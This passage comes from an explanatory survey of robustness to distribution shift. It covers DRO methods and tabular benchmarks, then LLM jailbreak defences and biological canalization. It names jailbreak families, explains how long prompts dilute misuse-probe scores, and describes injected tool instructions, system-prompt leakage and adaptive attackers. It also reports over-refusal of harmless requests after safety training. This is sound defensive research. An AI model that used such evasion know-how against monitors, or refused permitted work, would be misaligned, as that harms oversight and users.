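KL(Q, P)  =  sum over examples z of  Q(z) × log( Q(z) / P(z) )
```

A KL ball of any size around the training distribution can only reweight existing examples. Suppose there are ten training examples and the model gets two of them wrong. A distribution made up only of those two gives each a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10, so its divergence is log 5, or about 1.6, and a ball with a radius of 1.7 contains it. But an example missing from the training data has P(z) = 0, so giving it any probability makes the divergence infinite. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) describes this limit for divergence sets in general. CVaR DRO, which minimizes the average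 loss over the fraction of the data with the highest loss, has the same limit.

Divergence balls also contain many distributions that would never occur. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) points out that the examples with the highest losses are often mislabelled, so the worst reweighting may put most of its weight on them. If the loss only counts wrong answers, this kind of DRO has the same solution as ordinary training. Every error is then equally bad, so the loss under the worst reweighting depends only on the number of errors, and the model with the fewest errors is best by both objectives.

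A Wasserstein ball can contain new inputs because it is defined by how far the data would have to move. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into another. With 100 examples, a ball of radius 0.2 allows every example to move by 0.2, or one example to move by 20 while the rest stay in place. Adversarial training instead limits each example's move separately. The ball excludes any distribution that requires a larger average move, which can include small rotations if the distance compares images pixel by pixel.

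### Group DRO on the groups it was trained for

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the label. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and only 1,387 show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs both contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

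The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies each group's effect on the model by its weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

The table shows test accuracy on the worst group. "Strong penalty" means a penalty on large model weights 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, and "early stopping" means ending training before the model fits the data perfectly. For the last three rows, Sagawa and colleagues tried a range of such settings and chose the best for each method using separate validation data.

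| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| ERM, best settings | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
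| Equal sampling of groups, best settings | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO, best settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst group's loss. The model then fails on the worst group only at test time, because it has memorized that group's few examples without learning what they have in common.

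Regularization limits how closely the model can fit the data, so some training errors remain, and the two objectives distribute them differently across groups. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly even in training, because that group's 56 images barely affect an average over 4,795. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

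Models still generalize less well on small groups than on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This adjustment gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% under the strong penalty.

The fairest comparison uses each method's best settings, because the heavy regularization that helps Group DRO makes ERM worse. At those settings, Group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, but its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Sampling each group equally often achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, but none on MultiNLI.

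#### New domains

These results show that Group DRO can work very well inside its uncertainty set. Every test group also appeared in training, so the results are not evidence that it protects new groups. Sagawa and colleagues left shifts beyond the chosen groups to future work, though their additional experiments suggest that the group labels need not be perfect.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tests both situations. Group DRO again raised worst-group accuracy, from 71.0% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.4% on CelebA. The other two datasets had new domains. In FMoW, models trained on satellite images taken before 2013 had to classify land use in later ones. In Camelyon17, they had to detect tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

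Group DRO scored slightly lower than ERM on new domains, despite gains of 20 to 40 points on familiar groups. On FMoW, Group DRO averaged 51.9% and ERM 53.3%, and in the worst geographic region they scored 30.4% and 32.4%. On Camelyon17, Group DRO scored 68.5% and ERM 70.6%, a difference that could be chance.

### Just outside a Wasserstein ball

A target distribution slightly outside a Wasserstein ball need not be much worse than one inside it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove an upper limit on a model's excess loss, which is its loss on the target data minus the lowest loss that any allowed model could reach there. With high probability, the limits for the two kinds of training are:

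```
ERM:  excess loss  ≤  L × distance(source, target)            +  gap  +  sampling error
DRO:  excess loss  ≤  L × distance(ball, target)  +  penalty  +  gap  +  sampling error
```

The source is the training distribution, and the ball contains every distribution within a radius r of it. L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. The gap is the lowest possible loss on the source minus the lowest possible loss on the target. The sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. The penalty is the largest possible increase in the loss of the source's best model when the source is replaced by another distribution in the ball, so it grows with r.

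Suppose L is 1, the target is 0.5 away from the source, and the ball's radius is 0.2. The shift term for ERM is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For DRO, only the part of the distance outside the ball counts, so the term is 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3.

A mixture of 60% source data and 40% target data is 40% of the way from the source to the target. Its distance from the source is 0.2, which puts it exactly on the edge of the ball, and the remaining 60% of the way is a distance of 0.3. The ball therefore reduces the shift term even for a target outside it, and a target at a distance of 0.21 would have a shift term of only 0.01.

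This protection depends on assuming a limit, L, on how fast the loss changes. The same assumption would help Group DRO. If L were 1 and a third group lay within 0.1 of some mixture of the two groups with losses of 0.10 and 0.30, its loss could be at most 0.40. Without such a limit, a model could fail completely just outside either set.

The penalty can also cancel the reduction in the shift term. In this example it can be as large as L × r = 0.2, which brings the DRO total back to 0.5, the same as for ERM. The total is lower only if the loss of the source's best model rises by less than L per unit of distance. If it rises by at most 0.5 per unit, the penalty is at most 0.1 and the total at most 0.4. A radius above 0.5 would reduce the shift term to zero, but the penalty could keep growing with the radius.

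#### Why the bound may not mean a better model

Li and colleagues give a simple case in which DRO changes nothing. The developer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z equals 1 throughout the source data. ERM chooses x = 1, which gives zero loss. DRO minimizes the worst loss in the ball, which is 1 − x(1 − r). This falls as x rises (for r = 0.2, it is 0.36 at x = 0.8 and 0.2 at x = 1), so DRO also chooses x = 1. If z is 1.5 in the target data, both methods have a loss of 0.5. DRO reduces the shift term from 0.5 to 0.3 without reducing the actual loss.

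A related method, robust satisficing, does change the answer. It allows a fixed amount of extra loss on the source data in return for less sensitivity to any shift, so it has no boundary between covered and uncovered distributions. If the developer accepts an extra loss of 0.2, the method gives x = 0.8, with a loss of 0.2 at z = 1.5. It does worse when the shift goes the other way, with a loss of 0.6 at z = 0.5, compared with 0.5 for DRO and ERM.

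Li and colleagues find that DRO has the better bound when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can have the better bound when the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, so that the target distribution lies far outside the DRO ball.

A smaller upper bound on loss doesn't guarantee a smaller measured loss, since both methods may do much better than their bounds. The proof also assumes bounded data, a loss that changes gradually, and an exact solution to the DRO problem, but accuracy changes in jumps and training a neural network finds only an approximate solution. To calculate the shift term, a developer would need to know how far away the target data will be.

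### Tests on census, medical and financial records

Some of the broadest tests of DRO use tabular data, such as census answers or hospital records arranged in rows and columns. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In one task, for example, models predict whether a person voted in a US presidential election, with the South held out for testing. Ordinary tree-based models lost about 1 to 34 points of accuracy on the new data, depending on the task.

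The methods included DRO with two divergence sets and Group DRO, which used the training domains as its groups, so the test domain was a new group. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings of each method on each task and chose among them by accuracy on familiar domains.

No method consistently beat the ordinary tree-based models. The robust methods tended to have smaller accuracy gaps between familiar and new domains, but mainly because they were less accurate on the familiar ones. A model that scores 75% on familiar domains and 70% on new ones has a smaller gap than one that scores 80% and 70%, but it is no more accurate on either. The gap alone is as misleading here as the drop in accuracy from seen to unseen attacks can be for image classifiers.

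The comparison varied architecture as well as training objective, because the DRO models were simple neural networks and the strongest ordinary models were collections of decision trees. Gardner and colleagues also tried some robust objectives with other architectures and got broadly similar results.

#### When the same facts predict a different outcome

A distribution shift can change the inputs or how they relate to the labels. If a new region has an older population, the inputs have shifted. If people with the same age, education and job earn less there, the relation has shifted, and a model trained elsewhere may predict their incomes incorrectly even if its training data included many similar people.

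In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a testbed from five datasets on income, health insurance, residential moves, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They compared 22 methods on seven shifts, with over 86,000 configurations in total. In a larger collection of shifts, they found 169 in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. In 87% of these, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for more than half of the drop.

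Distributionally robust optimization had no consistent advantage. Its accuracy depended strongly on the settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. Tree-based models were competitive throughout but still lost a lot of accuracy.

Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, analysed 10,000 DRO models to find which choices mattered. The type of model (trees, linear models or neural networks) had the largest effect on accuracy in new US states. Changing the type or radius of the uncertainty set had inconsistent effects, and DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state. How researchers chose the final settings also mattered a lot.

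The worst case in the uncertainty set may be the wrong distribution to train for. Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution around Californian data did not resemble data from real states. When the researchers trained tree-based models on such a worst-case distribution from KL-based DRO, the lowest accuracy among 50 states improved, but accuracy across the states dropped considerably.

A missing input variable can matter more than the training objective. A model trained on Californian data to predict income was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Many of its errors involved jobs that depend on language, and the two places have different official languages. After Liu and colleagues added a language variable, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. They needed data from Puerto Rico to identify the problem, so this approach does not protect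 against an unknown shift.

#### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar and new domains rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, but Liu and colleagues often found only a weak relation. In the shift from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy in California explained 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico (R² = 0.19), compared with 84% for an artificial shift from younger to older people in which only the inputs changed.

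Pooling the tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. The 0.81 correlation is across all 15 tasks, and easy tasks tend to produce high accuracy in both domains for every model. Liu and colleagues compared models within one shift at a time, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

The studies also point to different causes. In TableShift, the gap was larger where the share of each label had changed more, and had no clear link to changes in the relation between inputs and labels. But the two kinds of change often occur together. For example, if people with the same jobs earn less in Puerto Rico, the share of high earners is also lower there. Methods designed for changes in label shares did not close the gaps in TableShift and often lowered accuracy in both domains.

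In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, pretrained on large collections of tables, on up to three TableShift tasks. Performance generally fell under the shifts, by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that did better on familiar data usually did better on the new data too, because their scores were higher overall rather than because they fell less. None of the nine used DRO, so the results mainly show that large-scale pretraining does not by itself prevent losses under shift.

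### Can a better-chosen set help?

Defenders of DRO can reply that these failures come from badly chosen uncertainty sets. A standard divergence ball is mathematically convenient, but it wasn't designed to reflect the differences between California and Puerto Rico. A set that better matched real shifts might cover more of the distributions the model will encounter and reduce the effort wasted on ones that never occur.

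*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* follows this idea by allowing only simple reweightings. A small second network takes the classifier's internal features and the correct label as input and gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the network's weighting rule simple. The network can single out waterbirds on land, because the background is a simple feature, but it cannot easily single out randomly mislabelled photographs, which have nothing simple in common.

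The table shows worst-group accuracy, including on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that may be toxic. Only Group DRO used group labels for the training examples.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

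Restricting the uncertainty set closed more than half of the gap between CVaR DRO and Group DRO on each dataset. JTT, a simpler method that gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong, did about as well but was less robust when the researchers added wrong labels to the training data.

The restricted set brought no clear gain over ERM on new domains. The better of its two versions scored 71.2% on Camelyon17, compared with 70.6% for ERM, and 32.3% in the worst FMoW region, compared with 32.4%. It still did better than Group DRO, which did worse than ERM on FMoW. Making the set more realistic avoided the loss of accuracy that comes from preparing for the wrong shifts, but it did not protect the model against the shifts in the new domains.

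Choosing a realistic uncertainty set can also be difficult. Namkoong tested DRO methods that guard only against changes in selected variables, and accuracy varied a lot depending on which variables were selected. Some selections used the variables that differed most between the training and target data, which a developer could not know for an unseen shift.

#### Sets made by a generative model

Wen and Yang use a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new data by gradually removing noise. Their uncertainty set contains the distributions that the diffusion model can produce while still fitting the training data well enough. Training alternates between updating the diffusion model to produce examples that are harder for the predictor, within the limit on fit, and training the predictor on those examples. Unlike a KL ball, this set can contain new inputs, and unlike a Wasserstein ball,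 it favours inputs that resemble the real data.

The models were trained on 438 Californian sequences recorded in 2023 and 2024 to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity. The 14 test sets came from earlier years in California and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table shows the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Training | Average over 14 test sets | Worst test set |
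|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary, with added diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Wasserstein DRO in a generative model's internal space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| DRO with the generative set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set had the lowest error on all 14 test sets and reduced average error by about 64%. Here DRO clearly helped on data from new places and years. But adding generated data without worst-case search achieved about three fifths of that reduction, so much of the benefit may come from more varied training data.

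KL DRO also did better than Wasserstein DRO, although only the Wasserstein ball can contain new inputs. Including new inputs is evidently not enough if they are the wrong ones or the training handles them badly. Wasserstein DRO did much better when it measured distance in a generative model's internal representation, which suggests that distance between raw values was a poor choice for this task.

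It is unclear whether these gains lie outside the uncertainty set. The limit concerns how well the diffusion model fits Californian data, which does not directly determine whether the set contains, for example, Texan data from 2021. Distance from the training data also did not reliably predict how hard a test set was. Queensland's 2021 data had a Wasserstein distance of 0.31 and its 2024 data 0.22, but ordinary training had a larger error on the 2024 data (0.0887) than on the 2021 data (0.0696). A developer who chose the radius by distance alone could therefore cover a shift that does little harm and miss a nearer one that does more.

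## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models also lose protection when inputs change in ways their training did not cover, but less consistently than image classifiers do. A detector trained on short prompts can miss most attacks in very long ones, while some safety training carries over to tasks quite different from those used in training.

### What replaces a perturbation set

No norm usefully measures how much a prompt has changed, because replacing one word can reverse its meaning, while translation changes every word and keeps the meaning. Researchers therefore sort inputs into families by phrasing, language, length or conversation structure. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. The families include translated requests, requests split into parts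 and persuasive paraphrases.

A list of families doesn't set a boundary on possible attacks or define distances between them. A developer can calculate whether an ℓ∞ change fits inside an ℓ2 limit, but can't calculate how far a persuasive paraphrase is from a translated request. Three of the twelve families are persuasive paraphrases written by different models, so training on two and testing on the third would be a mild test. In another family, nearly all the prompts contained the same underlying request, so a detector could do well by recognizing that request. The researchers built a version with 850 different requests to check for this.

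An image classifier should keep its answer when the image changes slightly, whereas safety training aims to prevent harmful answers whatever the prompt. A model that refused every request would pass any test that only looks for harmful answers, so results on unseen attack families mean little unless the test also checks that the model still answers harmless requests.

### Short and long prompts in Gemini's misuse detectors

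A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while long test prompts surrounded a request with code and could run to about a million. The researchers used no long prompts to train most of the probes or to choose the score at which a probe raises an alarm.

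| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest score only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
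| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the worst failures. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 harmful tokens a score of 5 and every other token a score of −0.2. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.32, and any positive average counts as an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.2, so the probe misses the same request. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

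Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. The rolling probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest. It did nearly as well on long attacks as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. The activations evidently already contained the necessary information, but the older probes combined it badly.

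Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on such prompts from 87.88% to 1.34%, so this failure came mainly from missing data, one of the three causes of narrow transfer in image classifiers. The added data helped less on attacks spread over several conversation turns, where the miss rate fell from 35.91% to 29.34%, and on requests rewritten as stories, where it fell from 43.39% to 35.50%. On publicly known jailbreaks, the miss rate rose from 2.40% to 3.33%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad protection needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

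Attack families in the training data were not reliably easier to detect. The rolling probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks, a type included in its training data, but only 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, which were not included. Some of these misses occurred because the researchers chose to count a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting the alarm level.

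### Perturbing activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations during training and leaves the input alone. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed using it against failures that developers have not identified. Earlier researchers had used it mainly against small pixel changes. With f for the layers before a chosen point in the network and g for the layers after it, the objective is:

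```
min over θ of  E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ) ]
```

Ordinary adversarial training adds the perturbation δ to the input x before the model f processes it. Latent adversarial training instead adds δ to the model's internal activations, on the reasoning that later layers represent an input more abstractly. If many differently worded prompts cause a failure by producing similar activations, a model that learns to resist those activations should resist all the prompts, including ones nobody has written. Perceptual training for images also measures change inside a network, but it must still find an image that produces the change. Latent training doesn't need a matching input, so it can use activations that no real input would produce. This widens the protection but may also train the model on cases that can't occur.

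The largest gains were on images. Casper and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on 18 attacks from Kang and colleagues that were not used in training, and plotted accuracy under attack against accuracy on unmodified images. Latent training improved the area under the best trade-off curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training made most models less robust to these attacks.

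The evidence for text was weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the extra improvement against unseen human-written attacks was only 1.1%. The comparison method also perturbed activations, where tokens first become numbers, so the two methods differed less than they did for images. With the language model Llama-2-7B, latent training suppressed undesirable text better than the comparison method on one dataset and about equally well on the other. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found latent training sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to set ε.

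### Are the training samples too alike?

Later versions of latent training search for the change in activations that makes the model begin a particular harmful answer, called the target, then train the model to refuse despite that change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this produces samples that are too similar to one another. Real jailbreaks can make a model comply directly, play a role, write code or answer in another language, but a fixed target covers only one of these behaviours at a time.

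Their method has no target answer. In each round of training it does the following:

1. Start with 64 random directions and add each of them to the activations at layer 10.
2. For each direction, measure the resulting change at layer 20, averaged over a batch of harmful requests.
3. Adjust the directions to make these 64 changes large and different from one another.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

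Step 3 maximizes the nuclear norm of a matrix C whose columns are the 64 changes. This norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its extent along perpendicular directions. It increases when the changes get larger or less alike. For example, two changes of length 1 have a norm of √2, or about 1.41, if they point the same way, and 2 if they are perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues trained on direct harmful requests, without jailbreak text, and tested against seven families of jailbreak. The table shows two of them. The scores measure how harmful the answers are, so lower is safer.

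| Model | Training | Requests in other languages | Code-style requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 15.78 | 23.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed target | 6.42 | 19.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Target-free | 3.66 | 6.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 9.97 | 22.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed target | 4.21 | 19.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | Target-free | 3.45 | 8.32 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 34.48 | 25.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed target | 11.26 | 22.81 |
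| Mistral-7B | Target-free | 6.20 | 8.88 |

Fixed-target training transferred well to other languages and poorly to code-style requests. On Qwen, it removed 59% of the harmfulness score for other languages but only 15% for code-style requests. Target-free training removed 73% for code-style requests.

The code-style requests may not count as unseen, because some of the learned directions made the model answer in code. The training had therefore covered that behaviour, even though no training prompt looked like the test prompts. Dai and colleagues' objection to perceptual training applies here too, since the gain may come from training on a larger set of perturbations rather than from better protection outside that set. Either way, the developer did not have to list the families in advance.

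In a further experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both did much better than training on one direction with a fixed target. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. Most of the 512 directions were redundant, but the experiment did not include a run with 64 similar directions, which would have separated the effects of variety and number more cleanly.

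Target-free training also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On Qwen, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 5.58% to 12.48%, though fixed-target training raised it more, to 21.51%.

### Natural wording and optimized text

A model can fail because its training prompts covered too little of ordinary language, or because someone optimized a prompt against that model. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, treat these as separate sources of error. They addressed the first by using a diffusion language model to generate varied, natural-sounding prompts likely to precede a given harmful answer, and the second by perturbing the numerical form of each training prompt. The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded across 100 kinds of harmful request.

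| Training | Optimized text | Random variations | Natural-sounding prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Perturbation training transferred to optimized text and random variations but hardly at all to natural-sounding prompts. Training on generated prompts had nearly the opposite effect, although it also halved the success of optimized text. The low figures for natural-sounding prompts in the last two rows don't show transfer, because the same method generated the training prompts and the test attack. Both kinds of training that used perturbations lowered the model's compliance with harmless requests from 66.0% to 46.4%.

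The benefit depended on the kind of variety. Sixteen generated prompts per harmful behaviour gave 78% robustness against the natural-sounding attack when the researchers chose prompts that worked on the original model, but 39% when they chose prompts that did not. Varied natural wording also did little for code-style requests. When Chen and colleagues tested Hu and colleagues' full method on Qwen, the score for these requests fell only from 23.34 to 19.42.

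### Cases of broad transfer

Length is one property of text that researchers can measure. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five language models against optimized text added to the end of a harmful request. Training with 20 added tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. Their theoretical bound on the error depends on this ratio:

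```
√(length of the added text in the attack)  /  (length of the added text in training)
```

Training at length 20 therefore gives the same ratio against an attack of length 400 as training at length 10 does against an attack of length 100. If attacks become four times as long, the training text only has to double to keep the ratio the same. The proof is for a single-layer linear model on a regression task, but success rates in the real language models also rose with the ratio. Both results concern transfer to a larger perturbation of the trained type.

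Detectors sometimes transfer to attack families they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training only on plain harmful requests, compared with 96.58% after training on three families. It refused about 10% of harmless borderline requests in both cases. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so the detector may have learned to recognize that shared goal.

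The choice of jailbreak families for training can still matter. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on different selections from five families. Some pairs gave especially good protection against unseen jailbreaks, and others gave less.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) found transfer to new kinds of task. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and outside tools. The training tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, were simple enough for a short program to grade. Another model wrote lower-priority messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-priority rule.

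Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Resistance to malicious instructions in the output of outside tools rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training left out jailbreaks because a program could not grade them objectively. Training on whose instructions take priority transferred further than practice against particular attacks, perhaps because the priority rule applies to any wording.

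Some apparent transfer can be a habit of refusing. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model would have looked better in tests on attacks alone, because its average robustness was even higher, at 95.7%. But its score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

### Attackers who keep searching

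A test on a held-out attack family uses prompts prepared without access to the trained model's responses. An adaptive attacker revises the prompt after seeing the model's response, so the attack can succeed even within a family the training covered. Such a success shows that the training left a weakness, but not that protection failed to transfer to other families.

Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They paid 127 people to attack the models on the types of task used in training, with bonuses for success. The success rate was 36.2% against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, and the attackers made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 compared with 33). They also trained another language model to attack the trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. The attacking model's success rate started low and climbed steadily, even though GPT-5-Mini had been trained on these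 types of task. Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their improved probes did not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much computation attackers and defenders need, using classifiers with up to 14 billion parameters. Robustness training often transferred to a new threat model better in larger models than in smaller ones. Even against the kind of attack used in training, though, attackers had the advantage at every model size tested, and their success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation. The advantage shrank as the models grew, so a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

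## Why would selection buffer only the variation a population meets?

Selection can reduce a trait's sensitivity to a disturbance only if the disturbance affects the fitness of some individuals. In a population that never meets the disturbance, a gene that buffers against it can spread only by chance or because it is useful in some other way. The second possibility is very important because one mechanism may buffer against several disturbances, and some robustness comes from how development works.

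### Canalization from Waddington onwards

In 1942 the geneticist Conrad Waddington used the idea of canalization to explain why embryos develop reliably into the same form even though their genes and surroundings vary. The Soviet biologist Ivan Schmalhausen gave a related account in the same decade. Both held that canalization evolves through stabilizing selection because it is useful in itself. If the average individual already has the best value of a trait, any disturbance moves individuals away from that value, so a gene that weakens the disturbance's effect should spread.

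In 1957 Waddington described how this could work for the external environment. Suppose warm weather makes an insect's wings shorter, but the best wing length is the same in warm and cool weather. Selection then favours a genotype that produces this length at both temperatures. De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) point out in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* that the best length must stay the same for this to work. If it differed between warm and cool weather, selection would favour wings whose length changes with temperature, an example of phenotypic plasticity.

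Canalization can be environmental or genetic, and the environmental kind includes buffering against random fluctuations inside the developing body (developmental noise). Biologists also distinguish buffering that selection favoured for its own sake from buffering that arose as a by-product. Hermisson and Wagner, in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, call these adaptive and intrinsic robustness, and propose a test that compares a genotype with mutants one mutation away that have the same average trait value and are at least as fit. If the genotype varies less than these mutants, its robustness is adaptive. An intrinsically robust genotype varies about as much as the mutants do, but less than ancestors that had a different trait value.

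### Selection on each sensitivity

A simple model shows why buffering might cover only familiar variation. Let a trait z depend on two environmental variables, such as temperature (e1) and salinity (e2), each measured as a difference from its average:

```
z  =  a  +  b1·e1  +  b2·e2
```

Here a is the trait's value in average conditions, and b1 and b2 are its sensitivities to the two variables. The best value of z is 0, and fitness falls away from it along a bell curve of width ω:

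```
fitness  =  exp( −z² / (2ω²) )
```

The logarithm of fitness is therefore −z²/(2ω²), and its mean depends on the mean of z². If e1 and e2 vary independently around zero with variances σ1² and σ2², the cross terms average out:

```
mean log fitness  =  −( a² + b1²σ1² + b2²σ2² ) / (2ω²)
```

The strength of selection to reduce a sensitivity bj is the rate at which this mean rises as bj falls:

```
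selection to reduce bj  =  bj × σj² / ω²
```

If the population never meets variation in salinity, σ2² is zero and so is selection on b2. Mutations that change b2 then become common or rare by chance. b2 may still happen to be small, so that the trait is not very sensitive to salinity, but selection will not have reduced it.

An extreme environment alone does not produce selection on sensitivity. A population that always lives at 30 degrees meets no variation in temperature, so selection can adjust a to suit 30 degrees without making the trait less sensitive to other temperatures.

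With ω² = 20, σ1² = 1, a = 0 and no variation in salinity, mean log fitness is −0.025 when b1 is 1. Halving b1 to 0.5 raises it to −0.00625, an advantage of about 0.019, or nearly 2% more offspring per generation. Halving b1 again adds only about 0.005, a quarter as much. Selection weakens as the trait becomes better buffered, so some sensitivity may remain even to variation that the population meets all the time.

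Hermisson and Wagner find more generally that mean fitness falls in proportion to the trait's total variance, both genetic and environmental. They find that selection for environmental canalization is strong enough to be effective when the amount of environmental variance is realistic and stabilizing selection is moderately strong. They therefore find it puzzling that most traits still have so much environmental variance.

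### Rare disturbances

If temperature varies in only one generation in 1,000, the average advantage of halving b1 drops from about 0.019 to about 0.000019 per generation. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift in a diploid population when 2 × Nₑ × s is greater than 1, where s is the advantage and Nₑ is the effective population size (the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift). For selection to outweigh drift here, the population would need an effective size of about 27,000, compared with about 27 if temperature varied in every generation.

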